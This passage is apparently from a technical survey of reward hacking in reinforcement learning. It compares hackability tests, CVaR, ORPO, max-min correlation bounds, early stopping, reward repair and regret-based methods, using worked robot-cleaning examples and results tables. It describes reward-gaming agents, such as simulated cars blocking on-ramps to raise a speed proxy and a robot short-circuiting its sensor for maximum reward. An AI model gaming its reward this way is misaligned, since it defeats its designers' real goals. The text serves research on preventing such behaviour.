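where r is the uncertain reward and β here sets the degree of caution. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the worst case. If r has a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions this is only an approximation, and it can fall below the worst possible value. A penalty of twice the variance corresponds to β = 0.25, for which the exact formula values the kitchen at 2.07, so the unanimous reversal disappears. Hahami and colleagues stress that the result is only as good as the distribution of r, and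 they recommend conditional value at risk when extreme values are common.

Conditional value at risk is the mean of the worst fraction of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply it to uncertainty about the reward. For a fraction 1 − α, they define it as

CVaR(X) = max over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)]/(1 − α),

where X is the return, which varies with the true reward. The best σ is roughly the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction, and the second term is the average shortfall below it.

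The worst-case rule can reject a gain under ninety-nine of a hundred candidates to avoid a tiny loss under the last. Conditional value at risk instead uses the average over the worst cases, here the worst tenth. Suppose the candidates are equally likely and the gain is 1. If the one loss is 0.01, this average is (9 − 0.01)/10, or about 0.9, so the change is acceptable. If the loss is 10, the average is (9 − 10)/10 = −0.1, so the change is unacceptable, although its mean gain is still 0.89. Value at risk, an older measure, depends only on the value at the edge of the worst tenth. It is 1 in both cases, so it misses the rare large loss. Brown and colleagues also reject it because finding the policy that maximises it is computationally intractable in general, whereas maximising conditional value at risk leads to a linear program in the visit counts.

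The method maximises a weighted sum of the mean return and its conditional value at risk. In one experiment, a factory decides when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive. With all the weight on the mean, the best policy never replaces anything. With all the weight on the worst 1% of cases, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Policies in between have a slightly lower average return but do much better in the worst cases.

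Javed and colleagues extended the method to problems with continuous states and actions. They score each batch of the agent's experience under every candidate reward and find the fraction of candidates with the worst scores. The risk term then adjusts the policy to do better under those candidates only. This takes more computation but no additional experience.

Conditional value at risk has no unanimous reversals when used as an objective, because lowering every return cannot raise the average of the worst returns. It can also be used to test a proxy, by requiring that for every increase in the proxy, the change in true return, averaged over the worst fraction of cases, is not negative. This is the mean-reward test when the fraction is 100%, and the universal test when the fraction is no larger than the probability of the least likely candidate.

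On a broad policy set, however, there is almost nothing between the two tests. If there are finitely many candidates, all with positive probability, and the test averages over any worst-case fraction below 100%, a non-constant proxy can pass only if every candidate is constant, equivalent to the proxy, or equivalent to the proxy's exact opposite. This is because averaging over the worst cases amounts to shifting some probability towards the candidates that lose most. The proxy has to be unhackable against the mean reward after every such shift, and some shifts change the direction of the mean unless all the candidates lie along one line.

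The third owner's proxy [1, 1, 1] matches her mean reward exactly, but it becomes hackable if she averages over only the worst 90% of cases. Suppose the robot cleans only the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing, then switches to always cleaning only the kitchen. The proxy return rises by 0.1. The true return falls by 1.8 under [2, 1, 0] and rises by 2 under [0, 1, 2], an average gain of 0.1. Over the worst 90% of cases, the average change is (0.5 × −1.8 + 0.4 × 2)/0.9, a loss of about 0.11.

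Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a policy rather than certifying a proxy for every pair of policies. One version of their method considers only the policy's advantage over a demonstrator. They tried it on a grid where a single demonstration kept to white cells, leaving the penalty for red cells unclear. A policy that was optimal for the mean reward took a shortcut through the red cells. The policy chosen for its advantage over the demonstrator avoided them when most of the weight was on the worst 5% of cases.

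## Do useful guarantees return if fewer policy comparisons count?

Brown and colleagues compare a policy only with a demonstrator. Limiting comparisons in this way is common. The guarantee must still hold for every admissible reward, but not for every pair of policies. Researchers usually compare the policy with a base policy, the one from which optimisation starts, such as ordinary human driving.

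Comparing new policies only with a base policy does not by itself give a useful guarantee. If the base policy gives every action some probability, every sufficiently small change in visit counts is possible from it, including the step v = u₁ − u₂ from the proof of Theorem 1. Some policy close to the base policy then has a higher proxy return and a lower true return, unless the proxy is constant or equivalent to the true reward. This is a short deduction, not a published theorem. A useful guarantee must also limit which new policies it covers, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

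### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that a designer usually has some typical behaviour in mind and picks a proxy reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. They therefore require the proxy and the true reward to be correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

To state this exactly, multiply a policy's visit counts by 1 − γ, so that they add up to 1. The result, μ(s, a), is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends on each state and action. Let p(s, a) be the proxy reward minus its average under the base policy, divided by its standard deviation under the base policy, and let t(s, a) be the same for the true reward. The correlation is

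r = Σ μ_base(s, a) × p(s, a) × t(s, a),

and it must be positive. A correlated proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this threshold because a designer whose optimised policy does worse than the base policy would have been better off keeping the base policy.

Suppose the first owner's robot cleans exactly one room a day. Its base policy cleans the bedroom on 49.5% of days, the kitchen on 49.5% and the attic on 1%. The true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are either [1, 1.5, 2] or [1, 1.5, 3]. A faulty dust sensor in the attic makes the proxy [4, 1, 2].

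The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.81 under the second, because the base policy rarely visits the attic, where the proxy is badly wrong. But a robot that maximises the proxy always cleans the attic. Its true return is 1, while the base policy's is 1.74 or 2.24, depending on the candidate, so the proxy is hackable against both.

The proxy [1, 1, 2] passes against both, since maximising it sends the robot to the kitchen, which is worth 2 or 3. It passes even though the robot can randomise, in which case only constant proxies would pass under the universal definition.

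The new definition is much easier to satisfy, partly because it does not cover policies that training passes through on the way to the optimum, and partly because a poor base policy is easy to match. If the base policy always cleaned the attic, no policy could do worse than it under either candidate.

### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

A designer can also keep a flawed proxy and limit how far the new policy moves from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance by the χ² divergence,

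χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base,

summed over states and actions. Dividing by μ_base makes it expensive to do often what the base policy does rarely. In the example, always cleaning the kitchen has a χ² of 1.02, and always cleaning the attic has a χ² of 99.

Let g be the rise in proxy return from the base policy to the new one, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true return, in standard deviations of the true reward, rises by at least

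(g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

The proof uses the error p − r × t, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the base policy, this error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². The rest of the proxy gain g must come from r × t, so dividing it by r gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward.

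The bound leads to a training objective that subtracts λ√χ² from the proxy return, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty is heavier when the correlation r is weaker. The method is called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

Maximising this objective does not always improve on the base policy. The base policy has a bound of 0, so the best attainable bound is never negative, but it may be 0. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which one policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a positive bound. They also construct environments in which maximising the bound gives the best policy.

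Language model training commonly uses a different penalty, which compares action probabilities in each state but does not account for which states the policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement, because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different states later. In a simulation of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's action probabilities, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

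The table gives their median true returns over five training runs in four environments. Higher is better. The figures for the two kinds of penalty use the best penalty strength in each case.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
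| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a lower true return than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. ORPO beat the base policy in all four environments and came close to training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control. In the tomato environment it did better than training on the true reward, which evidently didn't find the best policy there. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement.

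These figures overstate how well both kinds of penalty would work for a designer who does not know the true reward, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

The max-min method of Liu and colleagues trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward whose correlation with the proxy is r. For any new policy, the lowest true gain over this set of rewards has a simple formula. Any standardised reward with correlation r can be written as

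t = r × p + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with p. The first term contributes r × g to the gain. The contribution of e depends on how the new policy shifts its time between states and actions. That shift has squared length χ², of which g² lies in the proxy's direction and cannot affect e. This leaves a length of √(χ² − g²), and the worst e points directly against it. The lowest possible gain is therefore

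r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Liu and colleagues derive it using Lagrange multipliers. If r = 0.8 and g = 0.5, a χ² of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If χ² is 1.25 instead, the formula gives 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so the true return may fall by 0.2. Both policies raise the proxy return by the same amount, but the second makes more changes that don't contribute to that gain, and each of them might do harm.

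Since this formula is the exact minimum, the earlier bound can't be higher. It gives 0.09 and −0.21 in the two examples. But both formulas are positive exactly when g > √(1 − r²) × √χ², so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies. The proxy gain must exceed 60% of √χ² when the correlation is 0.8, and 95% when it is 0.3, so in the second case almost all of the change in behaviour has to directly increase the proxy reward.

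For the robot with the faulty attic sensor, r is 0.73 under the first candidate. The gains in the last column are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return, kitchen worth 2 | True return, kitchen worth 3 | χ² | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.53 | 1.74 | 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the attic | 4 | 1 | 1 | 99 | −2.86 |
| Always the kitchen | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
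| Attic 7.9%, kitchen 92.1% | 2.16 | 1.92 | 2.84 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| Attic 5.7%, kitchen 94.3% | 2.11 | 1.94 | 2.89 | 1.12 | 0.77 |

The policy with 7.9% attic cleaning maximises ORPO's objective, and the one with 5.7% maximises the lowest gain. Both improve on the base policy whichever candidate is true. The guarantee also covers the second candidate, because when the proxy return has gone up, a correlation above r can only raise the lowest gain.

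Always cleaning the kitchen is even better under both of the owner's candidates, but its guarantee is weaker. This is because the set also contains a reward that fits the correlation equally well and assigns far more value to the attic than to the other rooms. Under that reward, always cleaning the kitchen is barely better than the base policy. The method does not use the owner's knowledge that this reward is wrong.

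### Behaviour the base policy never shows

The guarantee covers only policies that keep to states the base policy sometimes visits and actions it sometimes takes there. Suppose the robot's base policy never cleaned the attic. The correlation would then depend only on the bedroom and the kitchen. It would be 1, because there are only two values to compare and the proxy and the true reward both rank the kitchen higher. Even if the attic floor might collapse, making cleaning there worth −1,000, the correlation would still be 1. Any policy that cleaned the attic would have an infinite χ², and neither formula would guarantee anything about it.

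In large environments, no one can compute χ² exactly. ORPO and the max-min method of Liu and colleagues both train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio of the two shares. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO as originally implemented trained the discriminator too little. The agent still spent some of its time on behaviour that the base policy never showed, about 0.04% in the traffic simulator. Training the discriminator for longer halved that share, and the max-min policy showed no such behaviour.

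Even a tiny share of unseen behaviour can substantially lower the average reward. In the tomato environment, ORPO spent 0.025% of its time on unseen behaviour. If the worst unseen step had a standardised reward of −10,000, this could lower the average reward by up to 2.5 standard deviations. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator found no unseen behaviour for any method, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have failed to detect some.

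### How the max-min method compares with ORPO

Liu and colleagues trained both methods on the proxy, then compared the true returns and the lowest gain over their set. The base policy's lowest gain is 0 by definition. The calculation leaves out behaviour that the base policy never shows.

| Environment | r | True return: base | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Lowest gain: ORPO | Lowest gain: max-min |
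|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The max-min policies have a much higher lowest gain in three of the four environments. On the actual true reward, max-min did better than ORPO in the pandemic and glucose simulators but worse in the traffic and tomato environments.

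However, every lowest gain in the table is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of these trained policies improves on its base policy. Keeping the base policy would have scored higher on the measure that the max-min method tries to maximise. A lowest gain of −268 at r = 0.3 corresponds to a χ² of about 80,000. A policy could reach that figure by spending 1% of its time on something the base policy does about once in a billion steps. An estimate based on samples can easily miss such behaviour, which may be why the lowest gain is hard to maximise.

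Choosing r is another problem. The guarantee requires the true correlation to be at least r, but Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the highest worst-case gain. In the traffic simulator, they trained a max-min policy for each of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the policies for 0.3 and 0.4 had a higher true return than the base policy, so the other seven had hacked the proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. With ORPO, two of the nine settings produced a lower true return than the base policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They suggest estimating it from a sample of states and actions labelled with the true reward, or minimising the largest regret over all values of r.

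A smaller admissible set gave better guarantees. One variant of the method requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The policy trained this way had a lowest gain of 0.20 in the traffic simulator and 0.65 in the pandemic one, so it improved on the base policy under every reward in the smaller set. But these figures used the features of the proxy, and the designer had left out commuting time in the first case and the political cost of lockdowns in the second. With the features of the actual true reward, which include these, the lowest gains were −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee no longer held.

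The lowest gain is also a pessimistic summary because it describes only one reward, which may be implausible. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 feature-based rewards at each of several correlations. The base policy had the lowest average return in both simulators, and the max-min policy had the highest over a wide range of correlations.

### Stopping before any nearby reward falls

The stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* is older and needs no base policy. It protects against every reward within an angle θ of the proxy.

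Let d be the change in visit counts from policy A to policy B, and let φ be the angle between d and the proxy's vector, after removing any part of the reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. A reward within θ of the proxy can be at an angle of up to φ + θ from d. A step lowers the return when this angle is more than 90 degrees. Some reward in the set therefore ranks A above B exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

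(J_P(B) − J_P(A)) / ‖d‖ < sin θ × ‖P‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of the change and ‖P‖ the length of the proxy's vector. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour. If it is high enough, no reward in the set can fall.

The rule is therefore to stop before the first step on the training path that would gain less than sin θ × ‖P‖ per unit of change. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, but its corollary has it right.) If the gain per unit shrinks along the path, as it does under steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point also has the highest worst-case return of any on the path.

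The rule's guarantee covers every pair of policies on the path up to the stopping point, not only neighbouring ones. The safe directions form a convex cone, so any sum of safe steps is also safe. Each policy is therefore at least as good as every earlier one under every reward within θ. This makes the proxy unhackable against the whole set of these rewards, as long as we compare only policies on this part of the path.

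For the earlier robot with time for at most one room and the proxy [1.2, 1, 1], the angle to the true reward was 28.6 degrees, so the threshold is sin 28.6° × 1.85, or 0.89. The proxy return rises by 1.85 per unit of change until the robot has used all its time, but by only 0.16 per unit when the robot then moves time to the attic. The rule therefore stops the robot once its time is used up, at a true return of 1.78 instead of the 1 it would end with if it continued.

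The same caution lowers the true return if the proxy is accurate about the attic. If the true reward were [2, 1, 1], only 14 degrees from the proxy, the robot would stop at a true return of 1.38, although further training would have raised it to 2.

The experiments that found a drop in true return in 19.3% of 30,400 cases also tested the early-stopping rule. They used gridworlds, random environments with up to 512 states, and decision trees, and they gave the rule the exact angle between the proxy and the true reward. True return never dropped under the rule, as the theorem predicts, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small. If a designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as optimising the proxy without any rule.

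The angle condition and the bound of Liu and colleagues turn out to have the same geometry. Let r = cos θ and g/√χ² = cos φ. Their formula for the lowest gain then becomes

√χ² × cos(θ + φ),

which is negative exactly when θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees. The difference is in how the two methods measure length and angle. The earlier paper gives every state and action equal weight, while the correlation gives weight to what the base policy does often.

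With the faulty attic sensor, the proxy [4, 1, 2] has a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward [1, 1.5, 2] under the base policy, or an angle of 43 degrees. If the three rooms are weighted equally, and only differences between rooms count because the robot always cleans exactly one, the angle is 131 degrees. The unweighted rule would then refuse any change that raises the proxy. The weighted methods can use the proxy's accurate information about the bedroom and kitchen, but they rely on the base policy to protect against the attic sensor's error.

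Later work has mostly used the weighted approach. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also suggested using the stopping point as a signal that the designer needs more information about the true reward. More recent work on repairing proxies has a similar aim, though it uses a comparison with a reference policy to decide what to ask.

### A guarantee for two policies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a human-written proxy and adds a learned correction. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected proxy, and people compare its trajectories (complete courses of events) with those of a reference policy. The method then adjusts the correction to fit all the comparisons so far. When people disagree with the original proxy about a pair of trajectories, the method is biased toward lowering the reward of the worse one rather than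 raising the reward of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high.

Once the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is guaranteed to be at least that of the reference policy. On the set of just these two policies, the corrected proxy is unhackable in the original sense of Skalse and colleagues, and it also passes the test of Laidlaw and colleagues.

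The theorem assumes that people judge a trajectory by its regret, meaning how much worse its actions were than the best ones available at the time. It also assumes that they compare every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other without making mistakes, and that the corrected proxy matches all their judgments.

Under these assumptions, the trained policy is optimal for the corrected proxy, so its trajectories have no regret under that proxy, and none of the reference policy's can have less. Since the policy did not change in the last round, people have already compared these trajectories. The corrected proxy agrees with their answers, so the trained policy's trajectories have no more true regret than the reference policy's. Averaging over trajectories gives the result for returns.

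The assumptions are demanding because every trajectory of the trained policy must be at least as good as every trajectory of the reference policy. If the reference policy randomises over all actions, one of its possible trajectories consists entirely of optimal actions, so the trained policy can satisfy the condition only if it is optimal too. The theorem does not show that the method ever reaches such a policy.

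The experiments did not meet the assumptions either, because the simulated people gave noisy answers based on total reward. The repaired proxies still produced policies that beat the reference policy in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. These policies also beat a baseline that optimised the original proxy with the best of the penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues, although that baseline received no human feedback. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random, where staying close to the reference would help little.

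A guarantee for two policies does not extend to a third. In the glucose simulator, optimising the repaired proxy for longer than during the repair eventually lowered the true return.

### Ignoring small reversals

Another way to weaken the universal definition is to keep every pair of policies but count only large reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do this for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the environment. They choose a tolerance ε and count a reversal only if one return rises and the other falls, each by more than ε.

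The same idea works for rewards. If the proxy and the true reward differ by at most c everywhere, the earlier bound on returns implies that the proxy's gain and the true reward's loss in a reversal add up to at most 2c/(1 − γ). They cannot both exceed half of this, so no reversal exceeds

c/(1 − γ)

on both sides. This is a short deduction, not a theorem from the paper.

If c = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1. In general, the limit cannot be made smaller. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first has a proxy reward of 0.505 and a true reward of 0.495, and the second has a proxy reward of 0.495 and a true reward of 0.505. Switching permanently from the second action to the first raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by the same amount.

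With a tolerance for small reversals, a useful proxy can pass against several conflicting candidates on a broad policy set. The first owner's robot can again clean any combination of rooms, with any probabilities. Her candidates are [1, 1.5, 2] and [1, 1.5, 3], and the proxy [1, 1.5, 2.5] lies halfway between them. The proxy differs from each candidate only in the kitchen's value, by 0.5, so no policy change can both raise the proxy return and lower the true return by more than 0.25. A change reaches that limit if the kitchen is worth 2 and the robot, which had always cleaned the attic and cleaned the bedroom five times in six, switches to cleaning only the kitchen. The proxy return then rises from 2.25 to 2.5, while the true return falls from 2.25 to 2. The owner may well accept that risk, since cleaning every room is worth at least 4.5.

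In the setting of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, both returns come from the same reward function, so one tolerance suits both. But a designer can divide a proxy by a million without changing how it ranks policies. No change of policy would then raise the proxy return by more than ε, so even a terrible proxy would pass. Requiring the proxy to stay within c of the true reward prevents this, because a proxy close to zero differs from the true reward by nearly the true reward's full size.

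Errors in the reward are also less dangerous over long horizons than errors in a model of the environment. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With a tolerance of 1 and a reward error of 0.01 per step, the limit above allows a horizon of 100 steps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove an exact limit for models. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most δ (in total variation distance) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the longest safe horizon is

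½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is only 11 steps. A reward error affects one step, but a wrong transition can put the agent in a different state and affect every later step.

The practical objection to this approach is that c depends on the largest error anywhere, which, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, can be arbitrarily large. The faulty attic sensor already gives c = 3. For a robot that cleans one room, this allows reversals of up to 3, although the true values of the rooms differ by at most 1 or 2. In the traffic simulator, the error has no finite limit, because cars stuck on a blocked ramp have ever longer commutes while the average speed, on which the proxy depends, stays high.

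## What if we measure how far the chosen policy falls short?

A hackability test checks how a proxy ranks policies, whether it covers every pair or only some. Regret judges the one policy that the agent ends up with. If the true reward is R, the regret of a policy π is the gap between the best attainable return and its own:

Reg(π, R) = max over π′ of J_R(π′) − J_R(π).

Hackability and regret do not determine each other. The first owner's proxy [1, 1, 1] can be hackable even though a robot that maximises it cleans all three rooms and has no regret under any of her candidates. Suppose instead that a robot has three options with true values of 0, 1 and 100 and proxy values of 0, 1 and 1. The proxy is unhackable on these three options, but a robot that maximises it may pick the option worth 1 and have a regret of 99.

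Hackability depends on two rewards and a set of policies, while a proxy's regret also depends on which policy training finds. A regret guarantee for policies that fully maximise a proxy therefore does not cover a training run that stops early. The links below between regret and hackability are short deductions, not published theorems.

### Worst-case, minimax and expected regret

For an admissible set T, Regan and Boutilier define a policy's worst-case regret as its largest regret under any reward in T. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy achieves:

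min over π of max over R in T of Reg(π, R).

If the minimax-regret policy has a worst-case regret of δ, no policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever admissible reward is true. A designer with a prior over the candidate rewards can instead minimise expected regret. This is the same as maximising the mean reward, because the best attainable return under each candidate does not depend on the policy she chooses.

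Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, a and b. Under the reward R₁ they are worth 10 and 8, and under R₂ they are worth 0 and 1. If the agent chooses a with probability p, its returns are 8 + 2p under R₁ and 1 − p under R₂, and its regrets are 2(1 − p) and p.

| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret | Average return | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
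| Always b | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| a with probability 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 4.83 | 0.67 |

Maximising the worst-case return selects b, because returns are always lower under R₂ and b is better there. Minimising the worst-case regret gives p = 2/3, where the two regrets are equal. Maximising the average with equal weights selects a. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to maximising the worst-case return, which they find too conservative. Here, choosing b over a loses 2 under R₁ and gains 1 under R₂.

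As with the worst-case return, no reward function ranks the minimax-regret mixture above both a and b, so a designer who wants the mixture has to choose it directly. But minimising worst-case regret never produces a unanimous reversal, because a change that lowers the return under every candidate also raises the regret under every candidate.

### Reference points, scale and irrelevant options

Planning for the worst-case return required a reference point. *Inverse Reward Design* tried several, and Liu and colleagues use a base policy. Regret always compares with the best policy for each reward, so there is no reference point to choose. When the third owner's robot had to choose one room for certain, measuring returns relative to the attic switched its worst-case choice from the bedroom to the attic. Under her candidates, [2, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 2], the bedroom has a worst-case regret of 1 and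 the other rooms have 2. Subtracting the attic's value from every room doesn't change these regrets, so a robot minimizing worst-case regret chooses the bedroom either way.

The scale of each candidate still matters. If we double R₂, so that a is worth 0 and b is worth 2, the ranking of the actions under R₂ stays the same, but the regrets become 2(1 − p) and 2p, and the best p falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

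Regret also depends on options the agent never takes. Add a third action, c, worth 0 under R₁ and 3 under R₂. The worst-case regret is now 3 for a, 2 for b and 10 for c, and no mixture does better than b. The agent therefore switches from mostly choosing a to always choosing b, although it never chooses c and the values of a and b have not changed. Hackability does not have this problem, because a reversal involves only the two policies being compared.

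### How much the designer has to know

On a broad policy set, the slightest doubt about the direction of the true reward usually leaves only constant proxies unhackable against every candidate. But regret, the amount by which the chosen policy's true return falls short of the best available, grows gradually as the proxy and the true reward differ more. If they differ by at most ε everywhere, a policy that maximises the proxy has regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This follows from the earlier bound on losses, because moving from the truly best policy to the proxy's best policy does not lower the proxy return.

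Even a great deal of uncertainty can be harmless. Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random environments, each with ten states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards. Their program started with only an interval for each reward. It repeatedly computed a minimax-regret policy and queried whether one reward was above the midpoint of its interval. It selected rewards that were still uncertain and that affected the value of either this policy or the policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case.

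Worst-case regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the total length to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. When worst-case regret reached zero, the designer had a policy that was optimal under every remaining candidate, but the candidates still disagreed far too much for a useful proxy to pass the universal test on randomised policies.

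In a second experiment, the task was to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards. When the program planned for the worst-case return instead, its questions covered 68% of the rewards and regret fell more slowly.

If T is a finite list and the designer knows the environment, a linear program in the visit counts finds the minimax-regret policy. The program minimises δ, with one inequality per candidate to keep the policy's regret under that candidate from exceeding δ. Intervals are harder, because the number of extreme combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknown rewards. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) credits Xu and Mannor with showing that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves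 every large case quickly.

Oh and Kim use the fact that a minimax-regret policy only needs to randomise over policies that are optimal under some admissible reward. Each such policy is optimal in one region of reward space, and their algorithm finds all of them by crossing from each region into its neighbours. Its running time is proportional to the number of these policies, which can be very large.

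### When every reward is possible

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) what happens when the evidence gives no information about the true reward. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

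Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy can have.

The proof pairs each true reward R with 1 − R. For 1 − R, it uses a new corruption function that first turns each reward x into 1 − x and then applies the old corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If its true return over t steps is G under R, it is t − G under 1 − R.

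Let M and m be the highest and lowest attainable returns under R. The highest attainable return under 1 − R is t − m, so the agent's regrets in the two cases are

M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

They add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. If we choose the environment and R to make M − m as large as possible, then M − m is the largest regret any policy can have, which completes the proof.

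The argument needs only one pair of rewards that fit the evidence equally well. The owner who did not know whether cleaning the bedroom was good or bad had such a pair, [0, 1, 0] and [0, −1, 0]. Every proxy passed her test for unanimous reversals, yet her minimax regret is 0.5. The robot achieves this by cleaning the bedroom half the time, which falls 0.5 short of the best policy under either reward.

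Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves a similar bound for proportional regret, which is the regret divided by the gap between the best and worst attainable returns. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change a policy's proportional regret, and reversing the reward's sign changes it from x to 1 − x. So if T contains both a reward and its negative, even rescaled or shifted in these ways, every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half.

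With only two actions, this bound holds whenever two candidates strictly disagree about which action is better. In the earlier example, R₁ and R₂ rank a and b in opposite orders, so the proportional regrets are 1 − p and p. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a fair coin.

### A prior does not protect against the worst case

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by adding assumptions. The observed reward is always correct in some states, called safe, and is corrupt in at most q of the others, called risky. The agent can reach every state and stay there. High rewards are also common: for any δ, at most a share δ of the risky states has a true reward below δ.

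They consider two agents. One maximises the expected observed reward. The other is a more careful Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. Their Theorem 16 shows that for any q above 1 there are problems of this kind in which both agents have a worst-case long-run regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states that is 0.99, out of a possible 1.

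The proof again uses two environments that look the same. After exploring, the careful agent settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. But there is another possible environment with the same observed rewards, in which this favourite state really has the lowest reward, 1/n, and the state with the lowest observed reward really has a reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt. The agent cannot distinguish the environments, so it stays in its favourite state in both. (The theorem requires a prior that leaves the agent with a single favourite, as almost all priors do.)

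This result is less damning than it sounds, because the careful agent minimises expected regret under its prior, while Theorem 16 is about its worst-case regret. The agent may give very low probability to the environment in which it fails.

Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among states with high observed rewards, a method called quantilisation. Suppose 100 states are risky, at most two are corrupt, and the agent picks at random from the ten with the highest observed rewards. In the problems behind Theorem 16, all ten have observed rewards above 0.9, so at least eight have true rewards above 0.9. The average true reward is then at least 0.72, and the regret is at most 0.28 instead of 0.99.

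### Evidence and correction

An ordinary agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reward against observations from other states. Everitt and colleagues also study feedback about other states, such as a supervisor's careful evaluation of a situation. Suppose at most q states give corrupt feedback, and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. The safe observation or the majority is then correct, so the agent can learn the true reward in finite expected time, and the careful Bayesian agent's long-run regret per step falls to zero.

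Their example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent observes the rewards (0, 1) from each state, the true rewards must be (0, 1). An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second cannot rule out (0, 0) or (1, 1). But staying in the second state is optimal under all three candidates, so minimax regret is zero even without the extra feedback.

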